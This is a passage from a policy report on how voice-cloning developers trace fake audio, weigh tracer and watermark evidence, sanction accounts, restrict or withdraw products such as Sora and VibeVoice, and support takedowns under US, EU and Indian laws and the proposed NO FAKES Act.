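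An equal error rate of 10% produces many false matches when someone compares many recordings. A bank with 100 suspicious calls has 4,950 pairs to compare, and if every call came from a different system, a 10% false-match rate would wrongly link about 495 of them. *The Hidden Cost of Pairwise Verification in Synthetic Speech Source Tracing* (Firc, Lička and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tested a much stricter threshold, at which only one unrelated pair in 1,000 would match. The tracers then found between 9% and 27% of true matches in a familiar collection and about 1% in an unfamiliar one. The comparison also failed for closely related models. The error was 49% for the large and small versions of one system, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

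A developer can improve its odds of identifying the system that made a recording by generating new reference clips with the model version in use at the time. In one of Firc's tests, using five reference clips instead of one reduced the error from 8.0% to 5.5%. A match can help investigators decide which cases to examine together, but it is too weak to use as evidence against a customer.

### What a hit is worth

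Suppose a developer made 30% of the cloned audio in circulation. A tracer flags 95% of the developer's own clips and wrongly flags 3% of everyone else's. Out of 1,000 cloned clips:

- Correct hits: 300 × 0.95 = 285
- False hits: 700 × 0.03 = 21
- Chance that a hit is right: 285 ÷ (285 + 21) ≈ 93%

If the clips arrive over a phone line and the false rate rises to 15%, the tracer makes 105 false hits, and the chance that a hit is right falls to 285 ÷ 390, or about 73%. More than a quarter of hits would point to the wrong company. This assumes the tracer still finds 95% of the developer's clips, which is generous for a phone line. If it found only 60%, a hit would be right about 63% of the time.

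The same tracer is far less reliable when it points to a small company.

| Developer's share of cloned audio | Clean recording, 3% false rate | Phone recording, 15% false rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93% | 73% |
| 2% | 39% | 11% |

Nobody knows the relevant figure, which is the developer's share of recordings like the one in question. Fraudsters may prefer open-weight models that keep no records, which would make a commercial service's share of fraudulent calls lower than its market share.

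A records search can change these odds considerably. Suppose the large developer searches its records for all 390 phone hits, and each search has a 90% chance of finding a clip the developer made. The searches would find nothing for about 28 of the developer's own clips and all 105 false hits. So when a search finds nothing, the chance that the developer made the recording drops from 73% to 21%. A second tracer trained on the same public collection would add much less, because it would probably make many of the same mistakes.

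### From the system to a person

Even knowing for certain which system made a recording does not identify who used it. A popular service may have millions of customers, and anyone may have downloaded an open-weight model.

A match in the records identifies the account that made the recording, but not necessarily the person responsible for the fraud. A fraudster may have paid with a stolen card or taken over an honest customer's login. If the account belongs to a reseller, the developer needs the reseller's records to trace the recording further. The customer may also have made the clip for a legitimate purpose, such as dubbing a company video, and someone else may have used a sentence from it in a fraud.

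In the Biden case, ElevenLabs's records could have identified Carpenter's account, but they would not have revealed Kramer, who ordered the recording, unless Carpenter had mentioned him there.

Before concluding that the customer whose account made the matching request is responsible, the developer should check where the voice sample came from, whether the customer made several versions of the same plea, and whether the file was downloaded shortly before the call. A login from a new country an hour before the request would suggest that the account was hijacked. Police should identify the person, because they can obtain bank and phone records that the developer can't.

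### How much proof each action needs

The standard of proof for each action should depend on how much damage a mistake would do. The standards below are a proposal, not an industry rule.

| Action | Minimum evidence | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the customer | A match to the account in the developer's records, plus signs that the customer took part in the deception | A watermark or tracer result that identifies only the system |
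| Confirm privately to the victim, a bank or the police that the system made the recording | A match in the records, a watermark that passes a strict test, or an intact signature | A classifier result presented as a certainty |
| Confirm it publicly | A match in the records and one independent piece of evidence, both checked by a second member of staff | Any number of tracers that learned from the same data |

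A ban takes away a customer's access and perhaps their livelihood, so the developer needs evidence about that particular customer. Requiring signs of deception before a ban protects customers whose login a fraudster stole or whose clip a stranger reused. The developer can keep the voice paused while it checks.

A developer can confirm privately on less evidence because doing so accuses nobody, and it can correct a mistake with the few people it told. A probability may also be useful to the police if the developer explains it. "Our classifier rates this at 84%, and on phone audio it is wrong about one time in seven" would help an investigator decide whose records to request. Without the error rate, the investigator may trust the 84% too much. Developers should be somewhat cautious even with a watermark. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis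 that presents AudioSeal, describes it as a filter for suspicious content and not as definitive proof.

A public statement is the hardest to take back. If a developer wrongly confirms, two days before a vote, that its system made a recording of a candidate, the statement may discredit a genuine recording, and a correction won't reach everyone in time. If the records have expired and only a watermark remains, the developer can still publish the watermark result with its false-alarm rate, making clear that it has no other evidence. The developer does not have to name the customer when it confirms that its system made a recording.

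Developers need to take the same care before denying that their system made a recording. If ElevenLabs had relied on its classifier's 2% score, it would have told New Hampshire that the Biden call almost certainly came from someone else's system. A developer can safely say "This was not made with our system" only if its records are complete and a search would have found the clip. In most cases it can honestly make a narrower statement, such as "We searched every recording our service generated between 15 and 21 January and found no match."

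## Stopping the misuse: accounts, voices, features and released models

A developer that has traced a fake to an account can block that account within minutes. But the fraudster may have other accounts, and other customers may be using the same clone or exploiting the same weak feature. The developer can also block the clone or restrict the feature, although each broader measure affects more people who have done nothing wrong.

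| Measure | When it is justified | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the records | Someone makes a credible report | The developer holds private material for longer |
| Suspend the account | The customer appears to be deceiving people | An innocent customer loses their work and perhaps their voice |
| Disable the cloned voice | The speaker didn't agree to the clone | Anyone else using the clone loses it |
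| Close linked accounts | Strong evidence shows that one person or group runs them | Relatives and colleagues may lose access |
| Block the person's voice for everyone | Fraudsters are likely to copy that person again | People who sound similar, and satirists, can't use the service as they want |
| Restrict a feature | Unrelated customers keep misusing it in the same way | Every honest user of the feature loses something |
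| Withdraw the product | Narrower measures have failed and the harm is serious | Everyone loses it |

### Stopping one customer

Staff should save the records first, partly because many services let customers delete them. The saved copy should include the voice sample, the text, the finished files, the payment reference and the login history. ElevenLabs reserves the right to preserve such information for the same reasons it gives for sharing it with the police. Holding one account's records for 90 days, and renewing the hold while an investigation continues, intrudes far less on customers' privacy than keeping everyone's records for longer.

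Locking the website login may not stop the misuse. Customers who write their own software connect with an API key, a long code sent with each request, and a key can keep working after the login is locked. Staff should also cancel the keys and end any live session. Ending a live voice-conversion session could cut off a fraudulent call in progress. In other cases, suspension stops new recordings, but the fraudster keeps any files already downloaded.

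A temporary suspension needs less proof than a permanent ban. If only one customer uses the cloned voice, pausing that voice is milder than either, because the customer can still use other voices.

Disabling a voice affects more people if the customer has shared it. Some of the thousands of people using the unauthorised clone of David Bateson's voice may have been halfway through a project when it disappeared. They had no right to the voice, but the developer should still tell them why it was removed. HeyGen's customers must also stop using a cloned voice when the speaker's permission expires or the speaker withdraws it.

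### Linked accounts and blocked voices

To find a banned fraudster's other accounts, staff need to look for what the accounts have in common. A shared payment card is strong evidence, while a shared network address is weak evidence because a university or mobile network can put thousands of people behind one address. A shared voice sample is stronger evidence when few people could have the recording. Thousands of strangers could upload the same presidential speech, but hardly anyone would have the same private voicemail from somebody's grandson.

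Suppose a banned customer shared a network address with 400 others, three of whom had also uploaded that voicemail. Closing every account on that address would shut out nearly 400 people who only used the same internet provider. The voicemail narrows the search to three accounts, which staff can review by hand.

Blocking all users from cloning a person's voice is justified when that person is likely to be a target again, either because they are famous or because a fraudster has already copied them. Private victims should be able to choose whether their voice is blocked, since the developer would have to keep their voiceprint. The block also needs an exception for speakers who later want to authorise a clone of their own voice, such as a politician who develops a speech disorder.

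### What four companies forbid

A developer's usage policy gives it the right to take most of these steps against a customer. The table compares the policies of ElevenLabs, Google, the video-avatar company HeyGen and OpenAI, whose *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. ElevenLabs's policy prohibits impersonation, as Latin Times noted in an article about a mistaken ban.

| Company | What counts as impersonation | Attempts | Sanctions | Satire |
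|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Impersonation, with staff weighing the purpose and context | Count as violations | Removing content, or restricting, suspending or ending access | Depends on context |
| OpenAI | Impersonation, and using a likeness or voice without consent in ways that "could confuse authenticity" | Trying to compromise someone's privacy and getting round safeguards both break the rules | Loss of access or other penalties | No written exception |
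| Google | Posing as a real person, living or dead, without saying so and in order to deceive | Google looks for them as signs of misuse | A notice, then limits on AI tools or the whole Google account for repeated violations | Google may make an exception for artistic work |
| HeyGen | Depicting or cloning a real person without explicit consent; a public figure's voice also needs HeyGen's written approval | Not tolerated | Blocking content, temporary or permanent suspension, or a report to the authorities | No written exception |

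The differences in wording would matter in a case like the Biden call. Carpenter said he believed the campaigns had authorised the voices. Under Google's rule, a moderator would have to decide whether he meant to deceive anyone. OpenAI's likeness rule depends on consent and whether the result could confuse people, so his intentions would matter less. HeyGen's rule would prohibit the call because he had neither Biden's permission nor the company's approval.

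A consent rule is the easiest to enforce, but it stops a comedian from mocking a president who would never agree to it. HeyGen also bans political content, so most political satire would break its rules even with consent. Its competitor Synthesia is more permissive. *Impersonation*, a page of Synthesia's guidance by Diaz-Gomes, allows customers to satirize public figures if they don't use a stock avatar or mislead viewers. But Synthesia's *Platform Integrity* page both allows satire "that uses impersonation as an artistic expression" and bans using any avatar to impersonate a private or public individual, so a satirist reading it can't tell which rule a moderator will apply.

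ElevenLabs used to ask whether a listener could tell that a recording was parody. That test is sensible as long as the moderator judges the recording by itself, because a caption saying "parody" disappears when someone forwards the audio. A recording of a fake president singing about cheese would pass, but one giving the wrong voting date would fail, even if its maker thought it was funny.

Counting attempts as violations lets a company act before any harm occurs, but many attempts are innocent. A fan might try to clone a singer's voice for a birthday message without knowing that the service forbids it. One blocked attempt should usually lead to an explanation rather than a sanction. Google can also restrict a customer's whole account, and it should use that power carefully. The customer could lose email and stored photographs, which is a much harsher penalty than losing the AI tool.

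### Mistaken bans and appeals

Joyce Esser, who lives in the UK, has motor neuron disease, which gradually takes away control of movement and speech. She used ElevenLabs to re-create her voice from old recordings and spoke with it by typing sentences into a device, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Woman Made Her AI Voice Clone Say 'Arse.'* (2025). ElevenLabs then warned her about inappropriate language. She believes the sentences that prompted the warning included "Come on, Hunnie, get your arse in gear!!"

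An ElevenLabs representative told Esser that the team had looked at the warning and would dismiss it, according to Vice's *Disabled Woman's AI Voice Clone Was Banned*. The company banned her the next day. It later restored her account and apologised, but Latin Times reported that the reason for the ban remained unclear. ElevenLabs said it knew of no specific ban on swearing.

Esser was not impersonating anybody, so a better impersonation filter wouldn't have helped her. Voice developers could prevent this kind of mistake by marking accounts that customers rely on to speak and requiring a second person to approve suspending them. If staff still have doubts, they can leave the customer's own voice working and block only the creation of new voices.

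Voice companies publish little about how often they get bans wrong. Anthropic, which makes the Claude text models, publishes counts that give some idea of the scale of the problem. The table combines counts from its *Transparency Hub* (2025) and *Transparency Hub* (2026).

| | January to June 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 690,000 | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 398,000 |
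| Bans overturned | 1,000 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3% | 11% |

As far as anyone can tell, these bans are not mainly about impersonation. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal* lists opening an account from an unsupported country among the reasons for a ban. The rise from 3% to 11% could mean that the company made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or that its reviewers got better at finding mistakes. The published totals aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

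Users appealed only about 3.5% of account bans in 2026, so the 42,000 overturned bans, 0.4% of the total, are a poor estimate of the error rate. If mistakes were as common among unappealed bans as among appealed ones, there would have been about 1.2 million wrongful bans. The true number is probably far lower, since spammers with hundreds of disposable accounts have little reason to appeal.

A voice developer can better estimate how many of its bans were mistakes by having staff re-examine a random sample of those that nobody appealed. Suppose it bans 1,000 accounts and 35 customers appeal, four of them successfully. If staff check 200 of the other 965 bans and find six mistakes, there are probably about 29 mistakes among the 965, compared with the four found through appeals.

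All four companies in the comparison offer appeals, although HeyGen says that filing one doesn't guarantee a response. HeyGen tries to assign appeals to a moderator who wasn't involved in the original decision, and every developer should do the same. A ban notice should identify the recording or behaviour at issue, so that an innocent customer can explain it. It should leave out which software signal flagged the account, because a guilty customer could use that to avoid detection next time.

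### Changing a feature: Sora and Grok

Closing accounts doesn't stop some abuse, because the product makes that abuse easy. When ElevenLabs limited voice cloning to its paid plans after 4chan users abused it in 2023, it let free accounts keep the ready-made voices and promised refunds to affected users, PC Gamer reported. The restriction was well targeted, since people who only wanted an article read aloud lost nothing.

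OpenAI made a similar change to Sora, the video app it launched in September 2025. From the start, its policy required living people to opt in before anyone could use their voice or likeness, but the software didn't always enforce this. Users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, and he took the matter to the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. In a joint statement published by SAG-AFTRA (2025) on 20 October, OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards for people who had not opted in.

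OpenAI gave dead people less protection than living people. After users made videos in which Martin Luther King Jr. used racist language, his estate asked OpenAI to act. The company paused depictions of him while it improved its safeguards for historical figures, according to the joint statement quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*. *OpenAI suspends MLK deepfakes on Sora after 'disrespectful' videos* reports that other estates could then opt out too. OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, which is a reason to treat the dead differently. But under an opt-out rule, a family has to discover the videos before it can act.

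OpenAI cracked down only after an outcry from estates and the actors' union (AP, 2026). Cranston had the backing of a union and two large talent agencies, but victims of fake kidnapping calls usually have no organization behind them. A developer could partly make up for this by setting its own threshold for reviewing a feature, such as three confirmed frauds by unrelated customers in a month.

The restrictions on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, followed a much more serious failure. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of Musk's social network X could ask Grok to undress people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual images of children. In mid-January X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for all users, including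 paying subscribers. It also blocked some image generation by location, DW reported, and limited all image creation through the Grok account to paying subscribers.

TechSpot (2026) cited reports that the clothing restriction was easy to get around. X's announcement concerned the Grok account on X, but people can also use Grok through its own app and website. A developer that restricts a feature needs to check every way people can reach the model, including through resellers' products, and then have testers try to get past the restriction before announcing that it works.

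In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found such images still on the service. A block on new images leaves old ones in place, so this doesn't prove that users could still make them, though the women pictured would have cared little about the difference.

The restriction didn't satisfy regulators either. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, called it "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the case was still open in October and now concentrates on X's duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom has made no finding yet. An EU ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people, took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs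 more AI rules or better enforcement of those it has.

That ban would be hard to copy for voice cloning. Banning tools that digitally undress strangers affects almost no legitimate customers, but the same software that clones a voice to narrate an audiobook can clone one to defraud a bank. Voice developers can instead restrict the riskiest combinations of features and voices, for example by refusing live conversion into any voice whose owner hasn't passed a live consent check.

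### Closing a product: the end of Sora

OpenAI's decision to close Sora, announced in March 2026, is a poor precedent for withdrawing a product over misuse because the company gave other reasons. A spokesperson told Engadget that demand for computing power was growing and that the research team would concentrate on robotics (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). Downloads of the app had also fallen 45% by January, according to Axios (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026).

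Closing the Sora app stopped people from making new fakes with it but did nothing about existing ones. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026) covers the decision. The human rights organisation that republished the article highlighted civil society groups' criticism that people harmed by Sora videos had no redress.

The closure could also destroy evidence. The app stopped on 26 April, and OpenAI scheduled the end of its service for programmers for 24 September. OpenAI says in *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* that it will then permanently delete users' Sora data, after any final export period. Deletion is good for most users' privacy, but a victim who finds a Sora fake of themselves in 2027 may be unable to learn who made it, much like somebody whose voice was on PlayHT. Before deleting anything, a developer should set aside the records of open complaints and give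 the public a few months' notice to file new ones.

### VibeVoice: a model that Microsoft couldn't recall

On 25 August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, a model that can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. Eleven days later it removed the speech-generation code from the project's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) explains that the company had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It doesn't say what those people did, how many there were or whether anyone was impersonated.

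The removal had little effect on people who already had the model. An open-weight speech model consists mainly of its weights, a large file of numbers learned in training, and the code that uses them to turn text into speech. Once someone has both, Microsoft can't make them install an update.

Other people could also pass copies on, because Microsoft had used the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the software as long as they keep the licence notice. By June 2026 GitHub users had made 5,466 forks (personal copies) of the project, according to legost.in's *VibeVoice*. Many of those probably lack the removed code, because Microsoft has since used the project's page to release other models, including one for speech recognition.

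Microsoft's withdrawal of its speech model VibeVoice made the model less convenient to use but didn't remove it from circulation. One programmer's public demonstration on Hugging Face was still running about seven months after the programmer posted a note there that Microsoft had removed the project (broadfield-dev, in *VibeVoice-demo*). Microsoft's own page lists the official demonstration as disabled but still links to the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

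Microsoft kept more control over its next speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime. It released the model in December 2025 with a set of voices already converted into numbers, partly "to mitigate deepfake risks". Anyone who wanted a custom voice had to contact Microsoft's team. A casual fraudster would probably use another tool instead, though a skilled programmer might still find a way to add a voice.

A developer in this position still has several useful things to do.

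- Take down the official files and demonstrations, which stops the least skilled newcomers.
- Ask the operators of public demonstrations to add consent checks or close. The MIT licence doesn't oblige them to agree, but the site hosting the demonstration may have its own rules against impersonation.
- Train a detector on the model's speech and give it to banks, platforms and researchers.
- Keep every released version, so that investigators can compare it with a suspect recording.
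- Fix the weakness in the next release, as Microsoft did.

The detector would help victims most, because it works on recordings made with copies of the model that the developer can't reach. Independent researchers need the official files to build their own detectors, so removing the files would hinder that work. The developer could avoid most of this problem by supplying the model to known researchers on request.

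### Should open releases carry the same duty?

The argument for giving developers the same duty over models they release as over those they host is that victims are harmed either way. Developers also gain reputation, free improvements by outsiders and future customers from open releases, and an exemption would reward them for giving up control. The misuse is also easy to foresee, and Microsoft warns on its own page that people could use VibeVoice for impersonation and fraud.

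On the other hand, nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and Microsoft can't suspend a user it doesn't know about. Open models also have benefits that a service can't match. Someone like Esser could run her voice on her own computer, where no moderator could take it away and no company would hold her recordings. An equal duty might also fall mainly on universities and hobbyists, who can't run a reporting desk at night, while criminals kept using models they had already downloaded.

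Another objection is that one more open model adds little risk. After VibeVoice's removal, a commenter on Hacker News pointed to a cloning project from 2021 and argued that people "have to live with this technology". This argument is persuasive for a 20-second call from a fake grandson, which older tools could already produce. It is weaker for a long conversation among four people, which was VibeVoice's new capability. Every developer can say that its own release makes hardly any difference, even while the releases together make fraud much cheaper and more convincing.

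It is fairer to judge each developer by how well it uses the control it has. An open-weight developer has most of its control before release. Before publishing a model, it should build a detector and test how easily a stranger can clone a voice with the model. If the cloning feature is the main danger, the developer can publish the model with ready-made voices and keep cloning on its own servers, where it can check consent and close accounts. Most people who wanted VibeVoice to make podcasts would have lost little under this arrangement. Researchers who study cloning would lose more, but they could apply for access.

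## Getting copies removed from the places that carry them

Closing an account or withdrawing a model does not remove recordings that people have already posted. A developer can remove copies itself only from its own site, which may include public links to customers' clips, a library of shared voices or, as Sora's did, a feed of users' videos. For copies on platforms such as YouTube or Telegram, it can only help the platform find them and decide quickly whether to remove them.

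### What the developer can supply

A moderator who receives a complaint has to work out whether the clip is synthetic, whether the speaker agreed to it, and whether it is satire or news. The developer can often answer the first question and help with the second.

| What the developer sends | How it helps | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation that its system made the recording | Settles whether the clip is synthetic | A synthetic clip may still be lawful |
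| The original file | Lets the platform compute fingerprints by its own method | May include material the customer never posted |
| Fingerprints of related clips | Lets the platform find versions nobody has reported | Depends on both companies using compatible methods |
| The customer's evidence of consent | Shows whether anyone checked with the speaker | A ticked box proves little |
| A named contact, with cover at night | Gets follow-up questions answered quickly | Costs money to staff |

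The platform can't easily get the first item by itself. ElevenLabs has said that its public classifier finds 80% of the company's audio "if the sample wasn't modified", but most posted copies have been compressed at least once. An answer from the company's own records is much better.

Suppose a fraudster generated 12 versions of a fake investment advertisement and has posted three. If the developer sends the platform fingerprints of the other nine, the platform can block them as they are uploaded. Staff should listen to those nine first, because the account may also contain innocent work. They can send the fingerprints without the audio, so the platform learns nothing about a clip's content unless someone uploads it.

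The developer usually can't make the formal request itself, because many takedown procedures require a complaint from the person imitated or someone acting for them. It can instead give that person a short signed letter, with a reference number and a named contact, that they can attach to complaints on multiple sites.

### Finding copies nobody has reported

The original file is more useful to a platform than its hash, because a hash matches only identical files and misses any copy that someone has trimmed, captioned or re-saved. Many platforms also recompress every upload, so the hash of the file the developer delivered may not match even the first posted copy.

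Acoustic fingerprints, and similar methods for video, can match altered copies of a fake, but they also match news reports that play the fake to expose it. Suppose a platform carries 1,000 copies, of which 300 are identical files, 600 are altered, and 100 are inside news reports or fact-checks. An exact hash finds only the 300 identical files. A fingerprint that recognises 90% of altered copies finds another 540, but it will probably also flag most of the 100 reports and fact-checks. If the platform automatically deleted every match, it would probably delete most of those too. It could instead remove identical copies automatically and have a person review the other matches.

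Neither method finds a new fake of the same person. YouTube's likeness detection tries to, by searching for a face instead of a file. YouTube opened it to creators in its partner programme in October 2025. A creator enrols with an identity document and a short video of their face, and the software looks for that face in other people's uploads. The creator reviews the matches and requests removal, and YouTube then decides whether the video breaks its rules, taking parody into account. At launch the tool searched only for faces, so it would have missed a cloned voice playing over a photograph of a bank.

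### The removal rules in force

Takedown laws mostly bind the services that carry a recording. They differ in what they cover and in how long the service has.

| Law | Content covered | Time allowed | Application to a voice developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Intimate images, real or AI-made | 48 hours from a valid request | Only if it also runs a public site for users' content |
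| EU Digital Services Act | Anything illegal under EU or national law | No fixed number of hours | Applies to customers' material it stores; less clear for generated audio |
| India's amended IT rules | Impersonation and intimate images, among others | 2 hours from the person's complaint; 3 hours from a court or government order | Applies to content the service stores or publishes |

#### The American 48-hour rule

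The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent. It also requires social media and similar sites to remove these images within 48 hours of a victim's notice, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal procedure, and they must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies they know about.

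The Act covers only intimate images, so it does not help people harmed by a faked chief executive or candidate, but its 48-hour limit is a precedent for a fixed deadline. A moderator can usually see whether a picture is intimate, though not whether the person consented. A fake political speech requires a harder judgement about satire and news, so applying the same limit to all impersonations would probably lead to more mistakes.

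#### Notices in the European Union

Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let anyone report content they consider illegal. The notice should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, and state that the sender believes the complaint is accurate. In most cases it should also include the sender's name and email address. The service must decide promptly and carefully and tell the sender its decision. If a notice makes the illegality clear without detailed legal analysis, a service that leaves the content up risks losing its legal protection as a host.

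The Act doesn't make impersonation illegal. A fake banker asking for deposits is fraud in any member state, but a misleading clip of a politician may be legal in one country and illegal in another. A developer's confirmation will therefore settle a fraud case more easily than a political one. National regulators appoint "trusted flaggers", expert organisations whose notices online platforms must handle first. A developer could pass its confirmation to one of them when a fake is spreading quickly.

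ElevenLabs accepts notices under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act and has named separate contacts for users and for authorities. EU customers have six months to appeal a restriction and can also take the dispute to an outside settlement body, whose decision isn't binding. Having these procedures doesn't settle whether a voice generator is legally a host. The Act defines hosting as storing information provided by a user at that user's request. Uploaded voice samples fit that definition, as do libraries of voices that customers share, like the one that held the clones of David Bateson's voice. Generated audio is harder to classify because the customer provides the text and the company's model makes the sound. The Act, which dates from 2022, doesn't specify whether such audio meets the definition.

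Even if ElevenLabs is a host for everything on its servers, a notice to the company can only get copies removed from those servers. The victim still has to send another notice to the social network where the copy was posted.

#### India's two and three hours

Since February 2026, services in India have had two hours to act on a complaint from someone impersonated in a recording or altered image, down from 24. They have three hours to obey a court or government order, down from 36. India's rules also treat services that let users create synthetic media as intermediaries, so the deadlines and the marking requirement both apply to them.

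Of the three laws, only India's sets a fixed deadline for ordinary impersonation, which is two hours. Removing a fraudulent advertisement that quickly could stop it before many people see it. But two hours is very little time to find out whether a clip is satire, and a platform that can't find out will probably remove it. A developer that replies the next morning is too late to help, so any developer with many Indian users needs someone on call.

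### How the proposed NO FAKES Act would work

A US bill would create a similar procedure for voices and faces generally. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone a property right in "digital replicas" of themselves, meaning realistic computer-made versions of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. Senator Chris Coons introduced it on 20 May with 15 co-sponsors. The Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The committee replaced the original text with its own version, which is described here.

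The procedure has six parts.

1. The person imitated, or someone with authority to act for them, sends a notice to an agent whom the platform has registered with the Copyright Office. The notice identifies the person and the recording, says where it is, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and that no exception applies.
2. The platform removes the recording "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" and takes reasonable steps to tell both sides.
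3. A site that mainly carries users' uploads also removes later uploads whose digital fingerprint matches the recording.
4. The person who posted it can send a counter-notice. The platform may then restore the recording after at least 14 days, unless the complainant sues.
5. The complainant can ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify the person who posted it.
6. The complainant can sue within three years of discovering the violation, or of when they should have discovered it.

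The right to complain belongs to the person whose voice or face was copied. A grandmother who lost money to someone impersonating her grandson couldn't send a removal notice, but the grandson could. A developer would need authorization from the person imitated to send one, and would have to state under penalty of perjury that it had it.

#### A narrow duty to match copies

The fingerprint duty in step 3 covers only copies uploaded after the platform has processed the notice. If 200 copies are already on the site, the complainant has to identify each one. The bill also lets the platform choose its fingerprinting method, as long as it is "effectively certain" not to confuse two different pieces of material. A hash easily meets that standard, so a platform could comply with a method that misses every edited copy. A fingerprint that also matches edited copies may not meet the standard.

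The committee's text requires neither a search for existing copies nor a filter that recognises altered ones, so it is much narrower than critics suggest. Inserra (2026), in *NO FAKES, Real Censorship*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, writes that platforms would have to deploy broad filters to remove "all other current and future content" containing the replica. Without those requirements, the text is better for free speech and worse for victims than Inserra suggests.

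#### What a subpoena would reveal

The clerk's subpoena would identify the person who posted the recording, who may only have shared a clip that somebody else made. The developer may know who made it, but the subpoena applies only to an "online service". A voice generator counts as one if it mainly gives the public access to users' uploads, or if it is another kind of internet service that chooses to register an agent. Most generators would probably not qualify unless they registered. If the generator doesn't qualify, a victim would need another legal route to get the customer's name.

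#### What a violation would cost

The sums below are minimums. The claimant can instead recover actual losses plus the violator's profits if that total is higher, and a court can add punitive damages for wilful violations.

| Who is liable | Minimum damages for an unauthorised replica |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A platform that made a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 per work |
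| A platform that did not | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |
| Any other company | $25,000 per work |

A platform that removes the material after a valid notice and meets the other conditions is not liable. Labelling the recording as AI-made is not a defence.

### Which tools the bill would reach

The bill protects most developers. A company that supplies a tool isn't liable for the replicas its customers publish unless the tool itself is of a prohibited kind. A tool is prohibited if it meets any one of these tests:

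- its maker designed it primarily to produce unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people;
- it has only limited commercial use apart from that;
- its supplier, or someone working with the supplier, markets it for that purpose.

An app that offers ready-made clones of 50 politicians without their permission would very likely count as a prohibited tool. A general voice-cloning service like ElevenLabs, which people also use for audiobooks and dubbing, would not, and neither would a model like VibeVoice. The supplier of a prohibited tool is liable only if it knows, or deliberately avoids knowing, what it is supplying. A platform that carries someone else's tool is liable only after it has received a notice or court order, or has avoided receiving one.

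Inserra imagines a tool that animates old photographs and argues that anyone in a photograph could get it shut down. The definition makes that unlikely in court, because such a tool isn't designed around specifically identified people. His worry is more realistic for an app store. A store that had registered an agent would keep its legal protection by removing the app when a complaint arrived, and might not check closely whether the app met the definition first.

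The protection for general tools also has a drawback for victims, because it doesn't depend on how the developer responds to complaints. A service that ignored 100 reports about the same fraudster would still be protected. The bill would preserve older state laws about tools, which can support separate claims, but it wouldn't require an ordinary voice service to trace a recording, suspend a customer or answer a platform's question.

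OpenAI supports the bill. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, 2026) quotes the company's head of global affairs as being "all in". The bill may be easier for OpenAI to support because it protects the company's general-purpose models. But if OpenAI ran another public video feed like Sora's, it would probably have a platform's duties for that feed.

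### The dispute over lawful speech

The bill has exceptions for news, documentaries, satire, parody, commentary and a few other uses, but the exceptions don't cover sexually explicit replicas. Critics argue that the exceptions are too narrow and that platforms won't rely on them anyway.

On the first point, Inserra objects that the list is closed and that satire must be "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest", conditions the First Amendment doesn't impose. He reports that Senator Peter Welch, a co-sponsor, said the bill was needed against an AI ad attacking a Vermont congresswoman because the ad "was not satire". This is good evidence for Inserra's concern, because if a co-sponsor would use the bill against a political attack, other politicians will probably try to do the same.

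EFF, an American digital-rights group, joined the American Civil Liberties Union and others in asking the committee not to advance the bill. EFF argues that platforms get no protection for honestly judging a clip to be satire or news, and that a wrong guess could cost up to $750,000 per work. EFF is right about the lack of protection. The committee's text limits damages for a platform that reasonably believed a clip wasn't a digital replica, but not for one that reasonably believed it was satire. The $750,000 applies only to a platform that hasn't made a good-faith effort to comply, and the minimum for other platforms is $25,000.

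Even $25,000 is a strong incentive to remove a clip. Suppose a platform thinks a clip is 90% likely to be lawful satire and expects the complainant to sue if it stays up. Leaving it up has an expected cost of $2,500 (10% of $25,000), plus some risk of paying the other side's lawyers, while removing it costs nothing under the bill. Few clips earn a platform close to $2,500.

Inserra cites a much larger but less persuasive figure from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, which claims that about 1,300 uploads could create more than $1 billion in liability. That total requires roughly the $750,000 maximum for each upload. At the good-faith rate, the platform would owe $32.5 million for 1,300 works, and only if it had kept them up after valid notices.

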